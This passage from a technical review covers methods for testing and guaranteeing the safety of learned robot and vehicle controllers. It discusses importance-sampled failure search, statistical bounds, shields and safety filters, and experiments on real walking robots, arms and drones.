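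Suppose 1% of the lobby robot's trips take place in a crowd, but a tester runs 10,000 trips and makes half of them crowded. A collision in a crowd then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and one on a quiet trip has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the robot has five collisions, all in crowds, the estimate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, or one collision per 100,000 trips. At that rate, ordinary testing would take 100,000 trips on average to produce one collision.

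The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can select every starting condition that could lead to failure, but a well-chosen Q makes it much more precise. Uesato and colleagues proved that the best Q is proportional to P(x) times the square root of the true failure probability. They approximated it by drawing ordinary starting conditions and keeping each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A pose with a predicted risk of 1% had a 10% chance of entering the test, while one with a predicted risk of one in a million had a 0.1% chance.

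The savings were much larger for finding a failure than for estimating the rate:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes to find one failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Typical saving | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Random episodes to estimate the rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14-fold | 34-fold |

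The estimates in the lower half had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The well-known figures of 198 and 3,100 therefore apply to debugging, and the smaller figures of 14 and 34 apply to a safety claim. Finding a fall took 77 hours of computing time with random tests. With the predictor, it took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

### When early failures are a poor guide

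The method relies on early and late policies failing in related ways. In the ideal case, the failure probability is a product g(x)h(θ), where g depends only on the starting condition x and h only on the policy θ. As the policy improves, h shrinks, but the difficult conditions stay the same. The predictor's estimate of h can then be far off without harming the test, because only the relative risk of different conditions matters.

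Slow but steady convergence suits this assumption well, because it yields many weaker versions of the same policy and many failures to learn from. Erratic convergence may violate it, because if updates keep changing what the policy does, the final version may have weaknesses that earlier versions did not.

In the lobby example, suppose a late update causes a collision on one in every 10,000 quiet trips, so that the true rate is about 11 collisions per 100,000 trips. There is a 61% chance that the 5,000 quiet test trips would include no collisions, and the estimate would then stay near one per 100,000. A test of 10,000 ordinary trips would be more likely to reveal the problem, since it would have only about a one-in-three chance of finishing without a collision. Importance sampling is still correct on average, because a collision on a quiet trip has such a large weight that the occasional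 estimate is far too high, which offsets the low ones. But a developer runs the test once, and the most likely result is an estimate that is too low.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like earlier ones. Their experiments include a small example, from a test that only repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found failures, but one of the five humanoids never fell in the test, although it could still fall from other poses. The learned predictor did better because it could generalize from old failures to similar poses.

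Uesato and colleagues also tested 50 versions of their humanoid policy from different points in one training run, with 160,000 random episodes each. The fall rate did not decline steadily, and the final version was not the most reliable. Some of this variation must be chance, since a policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes would have only one or two falls in such a test. After a long random test, 36 of the 50 versions had no failures, so the test could not rank them. Using the predictor, the researchers selected a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using the random test.

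They recommend having the network assign a higher risk to conditions unlike any in its data, so that the test doesn't undersample them. They also recommend running random tests alongside the targeted ones and using the random result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Targeted tests of trucks and cars

The early demonstrations used research policies in simple simulators. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested planning software from a commercial self-driving truck. A car cut in front of the simulated truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 ordinary runs, the truck never hit the car. By the rule of three, its collision rate under these conditions was below 0.15%.

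Warner and colleagues then searched for sequences of position errors that would cause a collision. The planner follows programmed rules and has no weaker versions from training, so they guided the search by how close the truck came to the car. One method trained a second policy by reinforcement learning to choose the errors, and 94.6% of its 300 test runs ended in a collision. The other trained a generative model on the most dangerous sequences found so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but its errors were much more probable. By their criterion, braking could not have prevented four of the nine, and the other five were failures of the planner.

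These percentages measure how well each search works, not how often the truck would collide in service. The reinforcement-learning method was also prone to finding the same pattern of failure repeatedly, and it converged poorly when its learning rate was badly chosen. In a preliminary test, nearly every run ended in a collision with suitable learning rates, but only 3% did when the rate was too high or too low. A tester with a badly tuned search could have concluded that the truck was much harder to force into a collision than it was.

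*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a targeted test, built at the University of Michigan, that does estimate a crash rate. The researchers simulate ordinary traffic from recorded human driving, make dangerous manoeuvres by the surrounding cars more frequent, and use importance sampling to correct the estimate for that increase. Unlike the humanoid test, this one changes what happens throughout a journey, not only how it starts.

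In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. After about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track, they estimated one crash per 332 miles (535 km), about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. A system that crashes this often would also have failed an ordinary test quickly. Accelerated testing matters more for a system close to the human crash rate, because ordinary testing would take millions of kilometres.

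The laps also revealed faults that nobody was looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. In other cases, Autoware kept going because it had the right of way and reacted only once another car was in its path.

In a separate test by the same researchers, which ran each test case three times, Autoware passed six of 14 driving skills. It had no collisions in 36 cases of another car cutting in. Even if all 108 runs were independent, the upper bound on its collision rate would be 2.8%. On a real test track, a Tesla with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases involving a dummy car or a dummy child. Liu and colleagues intended this only to show that such tests are feasible, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

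### Fewer trials on physical robots

Tests of robot arms have higher failure rates and much smaller samples. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, uses ten episodes per task. It cautions that this leaves an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy.

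Simulation can replace some of these trials if testers check how well it predicts reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran a robot arm on real objects and repeated each trial in a simulator. They then ran many more trials in simulation alone. In its simplest form, their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

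The second average uses only the paired trials and corrects the simulator's bias. The policies had learned from human demonstrations, but the method works for any frozen policy.

Adding 700 simulated objects to 60 tested both in reality and in simulation narrowed the 90% confidence interval for one policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.16. By the paper's measure of savings, reaching the same precision without the simulator would have taken over 25% more real trials. That policy's real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. In another experiment, the correlation was about zero and simulation saved no real trials.

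An interval of 0.16 is useful for comparing robot arms but far too wide for rare collisions. Simulation can't easily narrow it enough, because the simulator must itself be checked against real trials. By the rule of three, even a simulator that correctly predicted the outcome of all 60 real trials might still be wrong in up to 5% of cases. Simulation is meant to replace large amounts of real testing, but a developer would need three million real trips to show by paired trials alone that the simulator is wrong less than once in a million trips.

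### Conditions for a valid bound

A bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the lobby robot completes 3,000 ordinary trips without a collision, so its bound is 0.1%. If 1% of those trips were in a crowd, the test contains only 30 crowded trips, and the bound for crowds alone is about 10%. The test therefore can't rule out collision rates of up to about 5% during a conference that makes half of all trips crowded.

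The trials also have to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may not be, because they can share an operator or a setup, or follow one another in continuous operation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, notes that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the robot tried, however often it tried each one. A robot hand that picks up 20 objects 50 times each without failing has 1,000 successes. But if success depends entirely on the object, those count as only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% instead of 0.3%. Repeating a simulated run with the same seed adds no information if the simulator is exactly repeatable.

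Simulator error affects a targeted test as much as an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues checked their simulated human traffic against five years of crash data from Michigan and found 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation and 3.00 in reality. This is good evidence that the traffic is realistic when people drive every car, but not that the simulated drivers react to an automated car as people would. The test also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so it could not reveal failures of the cameras or other sensors. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes that simulated dangerous situations may also involve unrealistic behaviour or occur in unrealistic proportions, and uses records of real crashes to guide the simulation.

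The bound no longer applies after any retraining, because even one update can change many of a policy's decisions. The new policy may well be safer, but its count of failure-free kilometres restarts from zero unless the developer can justify carrying over some of the old evidence. A fleet of 100 cars at 40 km/h needs 25 days to cover 2.4 million km, so a developer who releases an update every three weeks would never finish a test. Corrections to conventional software have the same effect. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after Liu and colleagues reported it, so the measured rate of one crash per 332 miles applies only to the version with the fault.

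## Safety proofs and run-time safeguards that do not need convergence

A developer who keeps training a policy has to keep testing it. Some safety arguments avoid this repeated testing because they hold regardless of what the policy has learned. A developer can add a shield that blocks unsafe commands before they reach the motors, or let the robot choose only among controllers that are all safe. Even a policy that acts at random should then cause no collisions. A developer can also prove that a particular frozen network is safe, but has to repeat the proof after retraining. These arguments all rely on a model of the robot and its surroundings, and they fail if the model is wrong.

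### Proving that a frozen network is safe

A frozen policy is a fixed function, so a computer can calculate what it does over a whole range of inputs at once. *Reachability analysis* uses this to cover every possible run:

1. The developer chooses a set of starting states, such as every position near the lobby entrance at any speed up to 1 m/s.
2. A program calculates a range that contains every action the network could choose in those states.
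3. Using a model of the robot, it calculates a set that contains every state those actions could lead to.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from the new set. If no set contains a collision, the robot is safe for the period covered. If a new set lies entirely inside an earlier one, the robot is safe forever.

The second step is difficult for a neural network. Suppose a network sets the robot's speed from its distance d to the nearest person. One neuron outputs max(0, d − 0.5), another outputs max(0, d − 1), and the speed is the first output minus the second. Beyond one metre, the speed is always 0.5 m/s. But a program that bounds each neuron separately for distances of 1 to 2 m finds a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second, so it can conclude only that the speed is between −0.5 and 1.5 m/s.

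Splitting the distances into ten pieces narrows the result to between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s. With six inputs instead of one, splitting each into ten pieces would make a million cases, and a laser scanner can supply hundreds of inputs. Exact methods instead consider which neurons are on. A network with 300 neurons that can each be on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. A good program can rule out most of them without checking each one, but large networks remain hard to verify.

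A *barrier certificate* makes it unnecessary to follow the robot step by step. It is a function h that is negative in every collision state and at least zero in every starting state. If the policy can never take h from zero or above to below zero, the robot can never collide. For a robot approaching a wall, a suitable function is

h = D − v²/(2B)

where D is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and B is the braking rate. This is the distance that would be left if the robot braked now. A Lyapunov function can serve the same purpose, because a machine on which the function never increases can't leave the region below its current value. Either way, someone has to find the function and then prove the condition for every state in the region, which again means bounding the network's outputs.

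A failed proof may only mean that the bounds were too loose. If the network really is unsafe, the developer has to go back to training, as Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*. A shield avoids both problems because its proof doesn't involve the network.

### A shield between the policy and the motors

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain the principle with a train that has to stop before a point e on the track. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A. The shield always allows braking. It allows acceleration only if

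x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

where x is the train's position and v its speed. The second and third terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating for one period, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. If the train can stop in time before a decision, it can therefore still stop in time afterwards, whichever permitted action the controller picks. Repeating the argument covers the whole journey. Engineers can check the proof with a computer, and the controller can be any neural network at any stage of training.

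Under the rule, a lobby robot moving at 1 m/s may accelerate towards a wall only if the wall is at least 41 cm away, assuming the robot can accelerate at 1 m/s², brake at 2 m/s² and make ten decisions a second.

People move, so a shield for a robot working among them must also account for everywhere they might go. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used such a shield for a robot arm. At every time step, the shield plans one step of the policy's proposed movement followed by an emergency stop, then calculates all the space that the arm and the person could occupy until the arm is at rest. If their spaces never overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency stop that passed the previous check. The arm starts at rest, so a verified stop is always available.

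The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes methods that replace an unsafe action with a safe one, methods that move it to the nearest safe one, and methods that offer the policy only safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues compared the three on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. No run with these safeguards violated the safety limits, whereas the algorithms without them still did after converging. Replacing unsafe actions gave the best performance on average, and adding a small penalty for each intervention improved it further.

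### Random driving at a simulated crossing

Bouton and colleagues tested the idea on a car that has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, where it may meet another car and a pedestrian. The car can brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate.

Before training, they divided positions and speeds into a grid. For every grid state and action, they calculated the probability of completing the turn without a collision if the car took the safest action at every later step. The policy could choose only actions for which this probability exceeded 0.9999. If no action qualified, the car took the safest one. A deep Q-network then learned to cross quickly using the permitted actions.

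They ran 10,000 simulations of each policy. With both a car and a pedestrian present, the results were:

| Policy | Collisions | Average time steps to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of permitted actions | 0% | 87.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with permitted actions | 0% | 28.5 |

The random policy had no collisions even though it had learned nothing, so safety in this simulation did not depend on convergence. Training reduced the crossing time by two thirds. Bouton and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with different collision penalties, but it could not match this combination of speed and safety. With the highest penalty they tried, the car never left its starting position.

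By the rule of three, however, 10,000 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The method's promised limit of 1 in 10,000 rests on the calculation, and the simulations are only a check on it. Confirming that limit by simulation would take about 30,000 collision-free runs, and Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions.

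### Small risks that add up

The calculation also has a gap, because it judges each action as if the car will be as careful as possible afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with a short chain of decisions. The safest course in the example has a 10% risk of failure. Taking a risk at only the first or only the second decision raises the total to 19%. With a limit of 20%, checking each action separately would permit both risks, but a policy that takes both fails 27.1% of the time.

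The same reasoning applies to the crossing. If every step carried a risk of just under 1 in 10,000, a turn of 28 steps could have a total risk of almost 28 in 10,000, so the check doesn't guarantee the promised limit. The simulations suggest that the risk didn't build up this way. The random policy took 87 steps on average, and its collision rate was still below about 3 in 10,000.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can enforce a limit on total risk and still allow every safe policy. Suppose a lift takes a robot to one of two floors with equal probability. Each floor has a shortcut that always ends in failure, and the limit on the risk of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one floor fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both always fails. When the robot chooses the shortcut on one floor, the shield has no information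 about what the robot would have done on the other, so it must either block some safe policies or allow an unsafe one.

This conflict disappears if the permitted risk is zero. For nonzero limits, Heck and colleagues built a shield that at first permits only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the actions it can prove compatible with the limit. The shield is safe from the first episode, but it may need a very large record of past decisions before it permits many more actions.

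### Choosing among safe controllers

A developer can also do without a checker by letting the policy choose only among safe options. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues did this for a simulated drone that flies to a target and hovers there (*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, April 2026). They prepared a table of conventional controllers that differ in how strongly they correct errors in quantities such as position and speed. For each controller, they used a Lyapunov function to prove that a safe set of states is *forward invariant*, meaning that the drone can't leave it once inside. A deep Q-network then learned which controller to use at each moment.

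They compared the trained policy with versions that chose at random some or all of the time, using 40 simulated flights for each:

| Share of random choices | Largest pitch angle | Average reward | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0° | −1,873 | 27 |
| 10% | 18.0° | −1,914 | 206 |
| 30% | 18.3° | −2,143 | 515 |
| All | 18.8° | −2,353 | 987 |

No flight broke a safety limit. The largest pitch angle differed by less than a degree between the trained and fully random policies, but the random policy's reward was 26% worse. Training therefore affected performance far more than safety, as the designers intended.

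Forty flights without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of about 7%, so the claim depends mainly on the proof, which treats each controller separately. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, and a switch can happen when the new controller's function is high. Switching between two stable controllers at the wrong moments can make a machine unstable. It is encouraging that the random policy switched constantly without harm, but a complete proof would need either a single Lyapunov function that works for every controller or a sufficiently long minimum time between switches.

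### Models of brakes and people

The most serious objection to all these methods is that their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the model. Suppose the lobby robot's shield assumes braking at 2 m/s², but the robot manages only 1 m/s² on a wet floor. If the shield lets the robot accelerate when it is 41 cm from a wall, it needs 71 cm to stop and hits the wall.

Models of people are harder to get right than models of brakes. The pedestrian in Bouton and colleagues' simulation walks at no more than 2 m/s, so the model does not cover a child who runs at 3 m/s. The policy is also always given the direction in which the other car will turn. A designer can assume that people may move faster and in any direction, but the shield then has to keep the robot out of much more of the lobby. A person who can reach 2 m/s could be anywhere in an area of 12.6 m² after one second, four times the area for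 1 m/s.

Some collisions are unavoidable even with a good model. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often exclude collisions caused by others from the guarantee. The shield also needs correct information about where people are, so developers would have to verify the perception system for the guarantee to be complete.

Supporters of these methods reply that the model can be much simpler than the real world, as long as it allows for everything the real system might do. Engineers can compare it with recordings of brakes and pedestrians and widen its limits where necessary. This is again a form of testing, and the recordings may not include important rare events. But measurements of braking distances and walking speeds remain valid when the policy changes, unlike a count of collision-free kilometres.

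### Shields that are too cautious

A designer who allows for every possibility may end up with a robot that hardly moves. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious shield could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever. Shields also usually intervene only when the policy is about to do something unsafe, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this can force the robot into a safe but inefficient manoeuvre.

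Feng and colleagues reduce the caution by updating the shield with measurements made in service. Suppose the shield's initial model gives the lobby robot only half the braking it commands, or 1 m/s², so that it needs 50 cm to stop from 1 m/s. If measurements show that the robot gets at least 90%, the assumed stopping distance falls to 28 cm. The measurements are noisy, so the guarantee then holds only with a high probability, which the designers set in advance. The example also assumes that the relation between commanded and actual braking stays constant, so the proof would no longer apply if the brakes wore out after the shield had relaxed its rule.

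In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it would take the robot to a state from which it might not be able to stay safe. They prove that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with this filter in place. The best policy for the filtered problem performs as well as any policy that never fails, so a perfect filter doesn't reduce asymptotic performance. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will converge, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work.

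Their experiments used imperfect filters on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and fixed pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and it had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Another, which used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, had some violations but fewer than both unfiltered methods. Policies trained with the filters earned at least as much reward as the others. On the task that encouraged driving fast near a wall, training with the first filter was also considerably faster, because the car spent no time on crashes. In a test with a physical object, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) found that a learned filter let a strong manipulation policy work without unnecessary interventions.

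### Policies that depend on their shield

A policy that trains behind a shield may never learn to be safe by itself. If the shield replaces ten different dangerous actions with the same emergency stop, training does not teach the policy to prefer a safe action to any of them. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (November 2026) reports an extreme case in which a group of three simulated robots, trained using SAC with a safety filter, collided in 98.3% of episodes after the filter was removed.

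The simplest way to handle a policy's dependence on its shield is to leave the shield on after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that dependence is not a problem if the shield is also present in use, and *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) stresses that the guarantee never applied to the policy without it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy trains with the same shield it will have in use, so it can learn tactics that rarely trigger the shield. But a shield that is always necessary is also a single point of failure. If its sensor or computer breaks down, the policy may be worse than one trained without a shield.

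A policy trained with safeguards does not always come to depend on them. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) trained a simulated car to follow another on a motorway. Their *safety cages* are two simple rules that set a minimum braking level. One uses the headway, which is the time the car would take to reach the current position of the car in front, and the other uses the time until the two would collide at their current speeds. For example, at 30 m/s and a distance of 36 m, the headway is 1.2 seconds and the car must brake at 40% or more. The policy received a penalty whenever it broke the rules. In tests with the cages switched off, the policies trained with them drove more safely than those trained without.

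The penalty probably helped, since it lowered the reward for dangerous actions even when the cages prevented a crash. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* instead trains the policy to imitate the filtered actions. This makes the policy safer but does not give it the filter's safety guarantee. After this training, the three robots had no collisions without the filter, but a group of 16 still collided in 2 to 13% of episodes.

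### How far the methods scale

A shield works with a network of any size, but it needs a model of the world that a computer can analyse in time. Methods that calculate a value for every point on a grid become impractical as variables are added, because six variables with 100 points each require a trillion grid points. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit of one such method at four variables, and Oh and colleagues put it at six. Bouton and colleagues used a grid with 204 states for their own car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. They therefore analysed the other car and the pedestrian separately and permitted only actions that were safe with respect to both.

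Methods that track whole sets of states scale much better, because for most kinds of set the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Thumm and colleagues' shield ran fast enough for an arm with six joints. However, these methods can handle only certain shapes of set, and replacing a complicated region with a simpler shape that contains it makes the shield more cautious. Barrier functions take little computation to check while the robot is running, but they are difficult to find, especially with moving obstacles.

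For robots with dozens of variables, researchers increasingly train the filter itself. Oh and colleagues did this for a task with more than 40 inputs, and *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter and a backup policy for similarly complex systems. The backup policy and the estimate of what is safe are then neural networks too, so their reliability again depends on training. Oh and colleagues could prove their first filter valid because it simulated every stop before allowing an action, and because a car stopped among fixed pillars is certain to be safe, which is not true of a robot stopped in a busy lobby.

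### What slow learning still costs

With a sound shield, slow convergence reduces performance but does not cause collisions. The random driver at the crossing, for example, took three times as long as the trained one. Frequent interventions are also a drawback, since sudden stops are unpleasant for people nearby, strain the machine and take time to recover from. In simulated training of Thumm and colleagues' robot arm, the shield intervened on up to 7.5% of the policy's steps at first and on 2.5% once the policy performed well.

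Penalties for interventions were hard to tune. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the robot put avoiding interventions above everything else, and it performed badly. Thumm and colleagues instead checked each of the policy's actions in full before the arm started to move, and replaced any that might lead to an emergency stop. This reduced interventions to about 0.25% of steps with little or no loss of performance.

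An imperfect shield also fails less often when it intervenes less. Suppose a shield fails once in every 10,000 interventions because its model is slightly wrong. If a policy triggers the shield on 7.5% of steps, the shield intervenes 30 times in a 400-step episode, and the failure rate is about 0.3% per episode. If a policy triggers it on 0.25% of steps, it intervenes once, and the rate is 0.01%. Slow learning can therefore still make a shielded robot less safe, unless the shield's model is correct in every situation the robot encounters.

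## Learning experiments on physical robots

When a robot learns on hardware, slow convergence means more falls, more wear and more hours of supervision. Some robots now learn simple skills in minutes or a few hours because their developers build in part of the solution beforehand or have a person step in when something goes wrong. Training in simulation avoids most of these problems, but a policy that converges in the simulator can still fail on the real robot, and further training in the same simulator doesn't fix that.

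### Learning to walk

Smith and colleagues, cited in *SafeExplorer*, trained a real four-legged robot to walk in roughly 20 minutes. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) cut the time further, training a 12-kg four-legged robot to walk from scratch. They used CrossQ, a variant of SAC that needs only one network update per action, so it could keep up with 40 decisions a second. Learning to walk forwards took 20,000 decisions, or about eight minutes of motion. Each session lasted 17 to 30 minutes, including resets after falls, turns at the edge of the training area and a final test.

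The experiments compared joint control, in which the policy sets the target angle of every joint, with trot control, in which it only adjusts a built-in trotting movement.

| Place and task | Control | Falls in training | Top speed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, forwards | Joint | 15 | 0.85 m/s |
| Office, forwards | Trot | 38 | 0.30 m/s |
| Cobblestones, forwards | Joint | 19 | 0.25 m/s |
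| Cobblestones, forwards | Trot | 39 | 0.33 m/s |
| Cobblestones, any direction | Joint | 6 | None |
| Cobblestones, any direction | Trot | 43 | 0.25 m/s forwards, 0.15 m/s sideways |

The run with the fewest falls was the least successful, because the robot learned to stand still. Simulation was also a poor guide to how often the real robot would fall. Trot control caused no falls in simulation, but on the real robot it kept triggering the limits that protect the joints, which led to a fall about every 13 seconds of motion in the office.

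A real robot also has to measure its own reward. This robot had no contact sensors in its feet, and it systematically underestimated its speed. Even a fully converged policy would be the best one for the estimated speed, but it may not be the best for the true speed. Bohlinger and colleagues report one result for each combination of place, task and control, and they stopped each run after a fixed number of steps. Their results don't establish how much a second run would differ or whether the robot was still getting faster.

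Falls are not inevitable, even for a heavy robot. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a 60-kg four-legged robot from scratch in five runs of almost an hour each, and it never fell. Their method changes the reward as the robot tilts. The weight on forward speed is 1 − Δ, where

Δ = min(Σ (Rᵢ/τᵢ)², 1)

Rᵢ is an estimate of the robot's sideways or forward tilt from recent episodes, and τᵢ is the limit, about 10°. If the robot tilts sideways by half the limit, speed has a weight of 0.75 and staying level 0.25. At the limit, speed no longer counts. The method recalculates the weights at every time step, which avoids much of the delay that makes ordinary constrained training overshoot its limit.

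Other design choices made the task easier. The policy adjusted a rhythmic gait, and the joints that move the legs sideways stayed fixed. The random variation changed only once per episode, so the robot didn't jitter. A wheeled frame with slack ropes was there to catch the robot if it fell.

The robot reached 0.1 m/s after about ten minutes and 0.3 m/s after 40 minutes. Training stopped at 300 episodes, but in simulation the speed doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 m/s between episodes 250 and 500, so the real robot was probably still improving. A simulated one-legged hopper, which is much less stable, still fell when trained with this method.

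Humanoids are unstable, so Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, hung a 3.4-kg humanoid from a robot arm by elastic ropes. The arm held it up, detected failures and put it back on its feet. They had already trained its policy with PPO in 1,000 simulated environments with different physics. The policy received a short list of numbers describing the physics, and on the real robot PPO adjusted only this list. In an experiment with three seeds, twenty minutes of this training doubled the walking speed.

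Adjusting a few numbers is a much smaller learning problem than training a whole network, but the robot can learn only behaviour that the frozen network can already produce. The humanoid also remained attached to the arm in the final tests, so those tests don't show how often it would fall without the arm.

### Robot arms with human corrections

A robot arm can't fall over, but it can break what it handles, and it may never complete a delicate task by chance. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both problems with a system called HIL-SERL:

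1. A person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
2. A network learns to recognize success from camera images and gives a reward only when the task is complete.
3. The robot practises, and a person takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or goes wrong.
4. An off-policy actor-critic algorithm similar to SAC learns from equal amounts of human data and the robot's own experience.

The 12 tasks included inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took six. Each final policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. In the tasks with published learning curves, the share of time under human control fell to zero.

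Without human demonstrations or corrections, the success rate was zero on all three tasks that Luo, Xu and colleagues tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 100% for flipping an object in a pan, 48% for the memory card task and zero for the car dashboard task. Policies that only imitated people averaged 49.7% across the tasks.

A success rate of 100% can't rise further, so it doesn't show whether the policy is still changing. The single training time reported for each task also doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary.

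Success rates varied widely in later experiments with HIL-SERL. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran HIL-SERL's public code on five other tasks and got success rates of 0 to 17%. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 10% for an assembly task, 85% for pressing and an average of 58% over five tasks. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), HIL-SERL reached 100% on six tasks.

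The tasks, robots, operators and training times differed. *ReF-HIL*'s method reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes and finished at 92 to 100%. If HIL-SERL trained for a similar time in that comparison, it may still have been learning when training stopped. The error bars for both methods come from three batches of 20 trials with the same trained policy, as Luo, Wang and colleagues state, so they don't show differences between training runs.

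Supervision also takes up much of the training. In the *Preference-Calibrated* experiments, the average intervention rate was 47% with HIL-SERL and 32% with the new method. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates some of the supervision and needed 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL over three independent training runs.

### How human help changes the result

Demonstrations speed up learning because they show the robot where the reward is. An arm that moves at random might never insert a memory card, so it would have no success to learn from. Corrections add data from situations where the current policy fails.

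However, people make mistakes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections. An algorithm that keeps pulling the policy towards human actions can therefore settle on a worse policy than it would otherwise find.

Luo, Wang and colleagues trained a robot arm to route two cables, with and without a constant penalty for departing from a learned imitation of human actions. After about 70 minutes, the policy with the penalty succeeded 45% of the time, and the one without it succeeded 90% of the time. Both improved similarly at first, so the difference would not have been visible in the early learning curves. The comparison rests on one training run of each kind.

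If an attempt counts as a success even though a person stepped in to correct the robot, the learning curve overstates what the robot can do alone. Luo, Xu and colleagues also warn against repeatedly taking over for long periods and finishing the task, because the algorithm then overestimates the value of the robot's actions and training can become unstable.

### From a simulator to a real drone

Training on a physical drone is hard because one bad action can destroy it. Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) did all their training in simulation in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*. Their drone, 38 cm wide and 10 cm high, had to fly through a swinging frame with an opening of 80 by 25 cm. Their simulator can calculate directly how a small change in each command would have changed the flight, whereas PPO has to estimate such effects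 from many noisy trials.

A run counted as converged at the first of at least three consecutive tests with a success rate of 95% or more. In a version of the task where the policy received exact positions, all five runs of the proposed method converged, after 68 seconds on average. Four of five PPO runs converged, after 51 minutes on average. The fifth had not converged after 90 minutes and 4.5 billion steps, which would be more than two years of flight.

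The final policy used a camera and motion sensors instead of exact positions. Bianco and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from training and tested it without further learning:

| Test | Flights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 1,000 | 99.3% |
| More realistic simulator | 100 | 81% |
| Real drone | 10 | 80% |

Perfect performance in the training simulator would have added only 0.7 percentage points there, while moving to a more realistic simulator lowered performance by 18 points. In both failed real flights, the aircraft hit the bottom edge of the frame. This is consistent with an error in the simulated flight dynamics, but ten flights are too few to rule out problems with the camera or the starting position.

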